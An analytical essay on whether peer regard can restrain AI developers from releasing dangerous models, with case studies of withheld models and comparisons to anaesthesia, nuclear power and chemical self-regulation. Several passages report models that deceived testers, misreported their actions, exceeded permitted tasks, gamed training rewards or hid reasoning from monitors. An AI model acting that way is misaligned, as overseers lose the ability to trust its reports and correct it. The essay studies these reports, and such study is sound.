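Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains why an employer might pay more to someone whose degree taught them nothing useful. If studying is harder for less able people, fewer of them will finish, so the employer can infer that an applicant with a degree is probably more able. Withholding a model can be a costly signal in the same way. A lab that doesn't care about harm loses as much revenue by withholding as a lab that does, but it places no value on the harm it prevents, so it has less reason to withhold.

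Let *F* be the revenue and credit that a lab gives up, *R* the regard it earns from peers, and *G* any side benefit, such as free publicity or savings on scarce computing power. A careful lab also places a value *H* on the harm it avoids. It withholds the model if *R* + *G* + *H* > *F*, while an indifferent lab does so only if *R* + *G* > *F*. Peers can therefore tell the two apart only when

*R* + *G* < *F* < *R* + *G* + *H*.

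The table uses invented numbers, with *R* at 3 and *H* at 5.

| Situation | Given up (*F*) | Side benefits (*G*) | Careful lab withholds? | Indifferent lab withholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable model, no publicity | 7 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Valuable model, much publicity | 7 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Model worth little | 2 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Extremely valuable model | 20 | 0 | No | No |

The top row is the only case in which peers learn something about the lab from its decision to withhold. More regard would not help them there, because with *R* at 8 an indifferent lab would withhold that model too, and nobody could tell why any lab had done it. That would still satisfy people who only want dangerous models kept off the internet.

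### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening passage in plausible prose. It published a paper and a version about a twelfth of the full size, but withheld the full model, training code and training data because it feared people would use them for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

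OpenAI gave up very little by withholding the model. It had no product to sell at the time, and its paper, which reported record results on seven of eight language benchmarks, could earn citations whether or not anyone could download the model. Newspapers described the model as too dangerous to release. Many academics mocked the decision or complained that they could not check the results. A lab indifferent to safety would also have had good reason to withhold the model, so the facts fit well with the view that OpenAI did it for marketing.

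It does not explain everything, though. During the delay OpenAI gave outside researchers access to larger versions, worked on ways to detect machine-written text, and published what it learned. This work attracted far less attention than the original announcement, so doing it is modest evidence that at least some people at OpenAI meant what they said.

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced that he had built his own full-sized copy of GPT-2 and would release it, which would have made him briefly famous. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others, and wrote that he wanted to help establish a habit of caution before models became more dangerous. His copy had also proved weaker than the original, so he had less to give up than he first thought. Still, his peers persuaded him to withhold it when no regulator was watching.

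Two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own full-sized copy that August. They argued that withholding the model achieved little because they could reproduce it with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

### GPT-4chan and what condemnation cost

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes popular videos about machine learning, trained an open-weight model on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. He used the model to run bots that posted more than 30,000 messages there, without telling other users they were bots, and then released the weights on Hugging Face. He also advertised that the model beat GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that many developers treat as a safety benchmark.

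Several hundred researchers signed a statement by Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford condemning the deployment. They accepted that there might be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, but saw none for releasing bots on unsuspecting people. Hugging Face restricted downloads and then disabled them, after people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times.

Kilcher apparently lost little standing among people who build open models. Within a year he was helping to lead Open Assistant, an open alternative to ChatGPT that attracted more than 13,000 volunteers, and NeurIPS accepted the paper about its data. Rejecting a useful dataset because of an earlier stunt would have been harsh, but the condemnation seems not to have followed him to his next project. It may have deterred other people from trying something similar, though there is no way to measure how many.

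### Limited access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic sold access to its models, so it gave up sales by holding one back. Outsiders cannot tell how much it gave up, because large models are expensive to run and a lab that is short of chips may be unable to serve every customer anyway. The announcement also advertised Anthropic's skill to big companies that buy a lot of software. Both *F* and *G* were therefore larger than for GPT-2.

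Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and reported that it was the first to complete a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This gave peers reason to believe that Anthropic had something worth withholding, but they still disagreed about its motives and about whether its warnings were fair to open models. Anthropic could have been both frightened of the model and pleased with the publicity.

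Anthropic also continued to earn credit for what the model could do. The programmer Willison (2026) noted on his blog, in *1st August 2026*, that by the end of July Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to discover weaknesses in cryptography, at a cost of $100,000 in computing.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was meant for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. In tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

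The timing was awkward for OpenAI. Anthropic launched a rival model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day of the announcement, and OpenAI's annual developer conference began the next day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. But OpenAI had other models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two smaller models the week before, and a spokesperson promised more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI also kept the underlying model for further training, so it wasted little of what it had spent.

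Marketing is a much weaker explanation here than for GPT-2, because a company looking for publicity would hardly announce that its new product deceives users. Ordinary quality control is a more serious alternative to sincere concern about safety, since customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did. OpenAI was also under legal pressure. Asianet Newsable mentions a coming Senate hearing on rogue AI agents and a motion by Florida's attorney general to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

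OpenAI had made a different choice a few weeks earlier. It launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 even though it admitted that it was increasingly unable to control or monitor its systems, according to Cyprus Mail. By the end of the month, several more hacking incidents had come to light and Altman had joined the calls for a slowdown. This makes it hard to tell whether he had changed his mind or was responding to a change in what outsiders would tolerate.

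Peers' opinion of the decision is hard to gauge. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, placed it within a wider industry effort to slow down, but quoted only OpenAI's side. OpenAI now cites the decision in its favour. On November 18 it listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it had held back when it needed more time, and said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). By December 1 Gray Swan's tracker was showing results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If customers could already use that model, the decision had delayed OpenAI by about two months at most.

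### Credit for models nobody else can use

Developers can also show what a withheld model can do by publishing what it produced. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level mathematics problems and posted its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). In May it again used an unreleased model, this time to disprove a conjecture by Paul Erdős. About a month before the public could use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an early version of that model. Willison called this "OpenAI's turn to flex" after Anthropic's cryptography work. Google has reported advances too, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

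OpenAI made much larger claims in the autumn. On September 8 it announced that a model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unnamed internal model. It is working to release that model responsibly but has given no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

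On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had worked with an unreleased research version of Claude.

A lab that can publish the discoveries it makes with a model without releasing the model gives up less by withholding it, because the lab keeps much of the scientific credit. Withholding is then easier for the lab, but it is also weaker evidence that the lab cares about harm. The priority rule normally penalizes researchers for waiting, but it doesn't hurt a lab that can withhold the model without delaying publication.

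The method has drawbacks for anyone who wants less racing. A spectacular proof can spur on other labs by showing them what is possible, as Schawlow and Townes's theory of the laser did for their rivals. Labs also fight over priority for such results. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a related fluid problem and posted their papers on the day of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. Buckmaster accused Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, of urging him to take Alpöge's name off their work because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck rejected the accusation as "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

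### How far others have checked the mathematics

Credit of this kind should depend on whether the results are right, as an episode in October 2025 shows. An OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had only found existing papers that a website's maintainer had missed. Google DeepMind's chief executive called the episode "embarrassing", and the researchers mostly deleted their posts, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

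Labs now support many of their claims with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean confirms that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to check that this statement matches the famous problem and that nobody has added an extra assumption.

Alpöge's proof, which runs to 17 million lines of code, has passed both kinds of check. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the Lean language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which uses it to formalise mathematics, certified the statement and the proof within about a day, using several independent checking programs. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also verified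 the proof on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful checks, according to Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*.

Understanding the proof will take much longer. Alpöge has released no readable version because the machine-written draft exceeds 250,000 pages, and he admits he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. Winning the prize will also take time. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years.

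The results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are much less certain. About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one also undermined the other two. It revised 14 more. Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious ones.

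Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own area, and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified.

The collection also omits most of the failures. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published what it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a result OpenAI chose to publish for about 9 percent of the problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would let outsiders judge its ability from more than its successes.

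Even if all the proofs were correct, OpenAI would earn credit only for the model's capability, because solving a problem in number theory does not show that a model is dangerous or that its developer withheld it for that reason. Some mathematicians reacted with wonder and others with anger at the volume of unreviewed work, but no one is reported to have praised OpenAI's caution in keeping the model private.

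### Staff who doubt that the models can come out

In November 2026, more than two dozen sources described to Axios a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. The sources gave two main reasons: as models get better at earning rewards in training, they also get better at cheating for them, and the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or misreport it to their monitors. Some employees think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

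These are anonymous claims about systems that outsiders cannot examine, but they fit what OpenAI said publicly about GPT-6.1 Astra. They also make the marketing explanation less likely, because employees who want their company to stop training are unlikely to be promoting it. Some of these employees may hold Anthropic shares, which, according to IBTimes UK, first fell below their initial price in early trading on the day the report appeared. Nobody has shown that the report caused the fall.

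One proposal is for companies to keep future frontier models internal and sell outsiders only products made with them. This would look like restraint, but a lab might give up very little, since its own researchers could still use the model to make discoveries and build the next one. It would also not protect everyone outside the lab. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

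Peers who want to reward caution therefore have better reason to admire a lab that stops using or training a dangerous model than one that only stops selling it. According to Infobae, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The employees who want to slow down have mostly asked for less than a permanent halt. In July, 1,386 people at frontier companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for controlling the pace of development, so that a pause would be possible if necessary.

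### Whose regard each developer wants

The proposal to use standing as a restraint matters most for developers outside frontier labs. These developers want regard from different people, and some do not want it from researchers at all.

**Academics** are the easiest to influence. The people who signed the GPT-4chan statement also referee papers, sit on hiring committees and write references, so a doctoral student who ignores their opinion risks her career. But their opinion gives her a reason to withhold a model only if enough of them approve of withholding it and can see that she did.

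A start-up with customers cares about researchers' opinions mainly when it is hiring. Its customers want something that works at a good price, and most of them will never hear about a model it held back. A bank or hospital might ask for safety tests before signing a contract, which would give the start-up a reason to run them even if no researcher admired it for that. But this incentive exists only for products sold to careful buyers.

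Teams that publish open-weight models want users and recruits, and a competitor's caution can help them get both. On a Friday in July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed its own open-weight model to run more safety tests. Earlier that day, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests, according to a TechCrunch story relayed in Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*. OpenAI didn't release its model until August, and in the meantime Kimi K2 was an obvious alternative for developers who wanted a strong open model.

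Criticism from safety advocates may not worry such teams much. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, its documentation mentioned no safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said that skipping them would be extremely irresponsible, but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests and kept them private. It also called the model "genuinely impressive". An engineer choosing an employer could easily remember only the praise.

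Hobbyists are harder to generalise about, but surveys of open-source contributors offer some clues. Lakhani and Wolf (2005), in *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, asked 684 contributors to pick up to three reasons for their work. About 45 percent chose intellectual stimulation and 41 percent chose improving their skills. Only 11 percent chose their reputation in the open-source community, though 17.5 percent chose professional status. If model builders are similar, many would keep building for pleasure even if nobody admired them.

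Those figures may understate the desire for regard, because people don't like to admit to vanity. They are also two decades old. For *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, Gerosa and colleagues (2021) surveyed 242 contributors and found that reputation and other social motives had become more common, though learning and intellectual stimulation still mattered a great deal. They also found that newcomers often become more interested in their careers as they continue, while experienced contributors often become more altruistic. A hobbyist who starts to want a job in AI may come to care more about professional opinion.

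Even a hobbyist who cares intensely about reputation may want it from people who dislike safeguards. Some hobbyists specialise in modifying open-weight models so that they stop refusing requests. Their users thank them and compare their versions, and disapproval from a Stanford professor might even raise their standing with those users. A pseudonym also limits the damage from a bad reputation, since the hobbyist can start again under another name.

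### Who could withhold recognition

A hub such as Hugging Face has more influence over these developers than a conference does, because people find their models there. Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024) found in *The AI Community Building the Future?* that more than 70 percent of the models on Hugging Face had no downloads, while about 1 percent accounted for 99 percent of downloads. Because so few models get attention, developers benefit from a place near the top of the list.

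Hugging Face lets visitors sort models by downloads, likes or how quickly they are gaining attention. None of these measures reflects whether anyone tested a model for danger. The site could keep its present upload rules but reserve the most prominent places for models with a published safety test. Developers who refused to publish one could still share their work, so this would be milder than a ban. But developers could game the tests as they do other safety scores, and defenders of openness would object to a company deciding whose tests were good enough.

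Some evidence suggests that users reward careful documentation. Liang and colleagues (2024) studied 32,111 model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, and found that developers often left the sections on limitations and evaluation empty. The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads of those models rose moderately. This does not show that users were rewarding caution, because better documentation also makes a model easier to use.

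Conferences can refuse papers and awards, and can ask authors to explain how they decided what to release. These measures would influence an academic far more than an anonymous developer. Referees would also have to avoid rejecting a paper because they dislike something else the author has done.

Mathematicians have recently shown how a profession can use its recognition as leverage. More than 8,000 people signed a statement criticising OpenAI's hurried Navier–Stokes announcement, and an independent advisory group then published recommendations on how AI companies should share results. OpenAI consulted the group before releasing 722 mathematics manuscripts and included rules for citation and revision, though the group did not endorse the findings. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics went further and asked mathematicians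 to stop working with OpenAI.

The mathematicians wanted better proofs and fairer credit, not restraint, and OpenAI still released hundreds of manuscripts at once. But OpenAI changed some of its behaviour, probably because a mathematical result brings a company little prestige unless mathematicians accept it. A developer who releases a tool for breaking into computers doesn't need that kind of acceptance, because anyone can see whether the tool works.

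### One release against many refusals

Gatekeepers can make a release less rewarding, but they can't undo it. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 still circulates widely, as Transformer points out, although its original host removed it after people found that it could produce child sexual abuse material.

If 20 teams could build the same dangerous model and each had a 95 percent chance of independently keeping it private, the chance that all of them would do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. With 50 teams, it is about 8 percent. Real teams influence one another, which could raise or lower these odds. Leahy listened to people who urged caution, while Gokaslan and Cohen saw the ease of copying as a reason to release.

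Restraint can still delay a model's release even if someone eventually releases it. Suppose each team willing to release the model would take 24 months on average to finish it, and is equally likely to finish in any month if it hasn't already. With 12 such teams, the first release comes after about two months on average. Persuading six of them to hold back delays it to four months, and persuading 11 delays it to 24. Each additional team that holds back therefore adds a longer delay than the one before, but the last few to be persuaded are likely to be the people who care least about what their peers think.

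The number of possible defectors varies greatly with the activity. Only a few organisations can afford to train a new frontier model, and nearly all of them need to attract researchers who care about their employer's reputation. But thousands of people could remove the safeguards from a model someone else has released, each working alone over a weekend with modest equipment.

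## How caution became part of competence in anaesthesia and nuclear power

Anaesthetists and American nuclear plant operators both came to treat caution as part of doing their jobs well. Robinson had nuclear power in mind when he said OpenAI should hire people who know how to prevent disasters. The American chemical industry tried to build a similar habit in 1989, with much less success. Both nuclear and chemical companies knew that one firm's accident could ruin every other firm's reputation, so a shared reputation can't by itself explain the difference.

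### How anaesthetists learned from near misses

By a common estimate, anaesthesia killed about 1 patient in 10,000 before the reforms of the 1980s. At that rate, an anaesthetist who treated 800 patients a year would average more than 12 years between deaths, and could easily conclude that her methods were safe.

Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, studied near misses as well as accidents. *Critical Incidents during Anesthesia and Early Post-Anesthetic Period* traces his method to research on military pilots and defines a critical incident as a preventable mishap that harmed a patient or could have. For a study published in 1978, Cooper and his colleagues interviewed 47 anaesthetists, who described 359 such incidents. Human error played a part in 82 percent of them, while outright equipment failure accounted for 14 percent. The errors included letting breathing circuits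 come apart, changing gas flows by accident and picking up the wrong syringe.

Anaesthetists could now learn from hundreds of mistakes without waiting for patients to die. But Cooper (2007), in *The APSF*, describes his own perspective as an engineer's, and it took respected anaesthetists to change what the profession expected of its members. Ellison Pierce, a president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), set up its committees on patient safety and on standards, and founded the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) in 1985.

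Lawsuits gave hospitals a financial reason to prevent anaesthetic accidents. Harvard's hospitals bought their malpractice insurance from a company that the Harvard medical community owned, so they bore the cost of claims themselves. A Harvard committee studied the accidents there and wrote minimum standards for monitoring patients during surgery. For example, an anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout and check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. The nine Harvard hospitals put the standards into effect in 1985.

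John Eichhorn, who had led the group that wrote the Harvard standards, was also secretary of the ASA's new standards committee and showed it the text before publication. The ASA adopted an expanded national version in 1986. In *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, Eichhorn (2020) calls these the first detailed, minute-to-minute requirements for daily practice in modern health care.

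New instruments made the standards more useful. APSF credits electronic monitors with extending the human senses. A pulse oximeter continuously measures the oxygen in a patient's blood, so the anaesthetist can notice a shortage before the patient's skin turns blue. A 1990 review of malpractice claims found that breathing problems led to 35 percent of them, and that better monitoring could have prevented most of these.

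Colleagues could also see who complied. A surgeon or nurse knows whether the anaesthetist is in the room, and patient records often have a box to tick for the standard monitors. Once the ASA adopted a national standard, a patient's lawyer could ask why a doctor had ignored it. Someone who worked without the monitors would probably have looked out of date rather than confident. The profession could also take pride in having led the rest of medicine. APSF's *40 Years of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation* describes how the foundation promoted similar standards around the world.

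### How much safer anaesthesia became

Becker's ASC's *Dr. Ellison Pierce, “Father of Modern Anesthesia-Safety Movement,” Dies at 82* gives the most dramatic account of the results. Citing the Boston Globe, it states that Pierce's push for electronic monitoring cut deaths from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000 in less than two years. APSF's *The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation* claims more cautiously that his work contributed to a death rate below 1 in 200,000 today among healthy patients in developed countries.

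No single hospital could have confirmed the faster fall. To show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 1 in 200,000, researchers would need about 600,000 consecutive anaesthetics without a death. They would also have to decide which deaths to blame on the anaesthetic, which is hard when the patient was already very ill.

In 2002 Robert Lagasse, an American anaesthetist, challenged the popular figures and questioned whether anaesthesia deserved its reputation as a model of safety. He put the rate of anaesthesia-related deaths at about 1 in 13,000 in the hospitals he studied. His figure included sick patients as well as healthy ones, so it doesn't directly contradict the foundation's. But comparing an old rate for all patients with a new rate for healthy ones exaggerates the improvement.

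The cause of the improvement is also uncertain, because drugs, training and equipment changed in the same years. *The impact of “To Err Is Human” on patient safety in anesthesiology* accepts that anaesthesia became many times safer within a few decades, but argues that technology alone contributed much less than the profession's willingness to study human error. The evidence that anaesthetists changed their habits is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how many lives the standards saved.

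### Why nuclear operators inspect one another

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's other nuclear plants responded that year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Membership is voluntary, but INPO says every organisation licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has remained a member. It currently has 22 members.

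The operators had good reason to worry about each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every US reactor owner must help pay, up to a limit. The blogger Devanney, a harsh critic of the US nuclear regulator, calls this a "suicide pact". Operators could lose much more from the political reaction to an accident. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany closed all its nuclear plants, including those that had never had a serious accident.

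Competitors might pay for inspectors to visit a plant they don't own because an accident there could cost them money too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a badly run plant adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost each of the other 21 members $1 billion. The added risk costs each of them an average of $1 million a year, or $21 million in total.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, takes its title from this predicament. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other plants to watch operators at work, and then rates the plant. The ratings are not public, but INPO shows them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly rated plant has to face the people whose companies he is endangering. They know the business too well for him to explain away a bad rating easily.

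Insurers add a financial penalty. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that they refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

If embarrassment and higher premiums fail, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut a plant down. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice shown the NRC its findings about a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case. The paper quotes Rees calling the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The NRC also depends on INPO, and has left some of its oversight of training to it. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's assessments are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

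It also helped that nuclear operators had little reason to hide safety lessons from one another. King and Lenox point out that government regulation limited competition in the industry, so a utility was unlikely to lose customers by telling another how to prevent a pump failure.

### What the performance record can show

American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, and around 90 percent in most years since the early 2000s. Output doesn't measure safety, but many of the faults that force a reactor to shut down suddenly are also warnings of something worse. INPO executive Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Careful operators are therefore usually profitable, which makes it much easier for engineers to admire caution. Camacho also cites 1998 modelling from MIT, which found that INPO's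 work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

Rees considered INPO highly successful, but every operator joined, so there are no similar companies outside it to compare with its members. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and changes in the electricity market later rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. Even Place gave the utilities' own teams most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

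Inspectors also miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time.

New reactor companies will help determine whether INPO's standards outlast the generation that remembers Three Mile Island. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers, Camacho reports. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully before it knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors, and that adapting INPO's model to smaller reactors also raised questions. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, thought start-ups were more likely to see INPO as red tape because they had not yet experienced its benefits. Oklo, a start-up that Altman has supported,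 hoped to join. Many of these companies are still years from generating electricity, and insurers may yet persuade them to join.

### Why the chemical industry's badge achieved less

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

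The association asked companies to assess their own progress and did not require anyone to check. It also let them choose their own targets. King and Lenox note that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and a member of its board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

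The companies that least deserve this kind of badge can benefit most from it, because they have the most to fear from lawsuits and protesters. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when nobody checks whether a company deserves its badge.

| | Strong performer | Weak performer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the badge | 3 | 5 |
| Membership fee | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of meeting the code | 1 | 6 |
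| Gain from joining if nobody checks | 2 | 4 |
| Gain from joining if everyone must comply | 1 | −2 |

Without checks, both companies can skip the work, and the weak one gains more by joining, so the badge is no longer a costly signal. Occasional checks may not be enough. If the association catches and expels a shirking member with probability *q*, the weak company expects to gain 5(1 − *q*) − 1, so it will join and shirk unless *q* is at least 0.8. An outside regulator can deter shirking at a lower *q* because it can take away more than the value of the badge. If *q* is only 0.5 but a regulator also imposes a penalty of 5 on anyone caught, the weak company expects to lose 1 by joining and shirking, so it stays out.

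King and Lenox tested the programme with pollution reports from 3,606 chemical plants, covering 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's weighted emissions, *E*, with the amount they would expect from a plant with *s* employees in the same branch of the industry that year:

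relative emissions = *E* − (α + β₁*s* + β₂*s*²).

The α and β terms come from fitting a curve to all the plants in that branch. King and Lenox standardised the result so that they could compare branches. A positive score means a plant is dirtier than others of its size and type.

In 1990, members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. The programme is better described as sheltering weak performers than as attracting them. Most had probably not joined for the badge, because the association imposed the programme on companies that already belonged to it. King and Lenox also found no later rush of dirty companies to join, and no sign of clean ones leaving.

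Members did not improve faster than non-members. In one analysis they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own record. In that second analysis, they could estimate the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

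### Fewer accidents but more pollution

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion from data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase was equal to roughly four years of normal decline.

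Companies with unusual pollution problems may have been more likely to join Responsible Care. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains how the researchers allowed for this. If local politics forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey should not directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is probably due to membership. This reasoning fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

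The same two researchers found that the programme did much better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66, a reduction that would still save the industry about $180 million a year.

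One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while legal pollution mostly harms other people. Members would then have had good reason to use each other's advice about explosions, even without inspections. The nuclear industry's experience with expensive shutdowns fits this explanation.

The association gradually became stricter. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, it began telling a committee of its board in 1996 which members were lagging, and in 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and circulate the results among them. From 2005 it required members to be certified by an outside body. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives King and Lenox's research some credit for the reforms.

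But outside certification made no measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no clear effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no clear effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

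The certifiers may have checked the wrong thing. Nash describes an earlier, optional review whose reviewers confirmed, for example, that a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but didn't judge whether the plan would work. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, watch people run the reactor.

Chemical distributors went further. Their association required outside audits and expelled nine companies that refused an on-site review. It did so largely because manufacturers had started inspecting their distributors and were prepared to stop dealing with bad ones. Nash had no data on whether these measures reduced pollution or accidents, but they gave the distributors' association an authority over its members that the manufacturers' association lacked.

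### Which conditions AI developers meet

Five conditions help separate the two successes from Responsible Care. The table describes Responsible Care as it was in the 1990s.

| Condition | Anaesthesia | Nuclear power | Responsible Care | Frontier labs | Diffuse developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared liability | Partly, through insurance | Yes | Reputation only | Reputation only | Hardly any |
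| Frequent feedback | Yes | Yes | For accidents more than pollution | For common faults only | Rarely |
| Inspection | By colleagues in the room | By peers and the NRC | Optional | Mostly by invitation | Hardly any |
| Control of entry | Medical licences | Reactor licences | Weak | No | No |
| Outside enforcement | Courts and hospitals | NRC and insurers | Little | New and patchy | Little |

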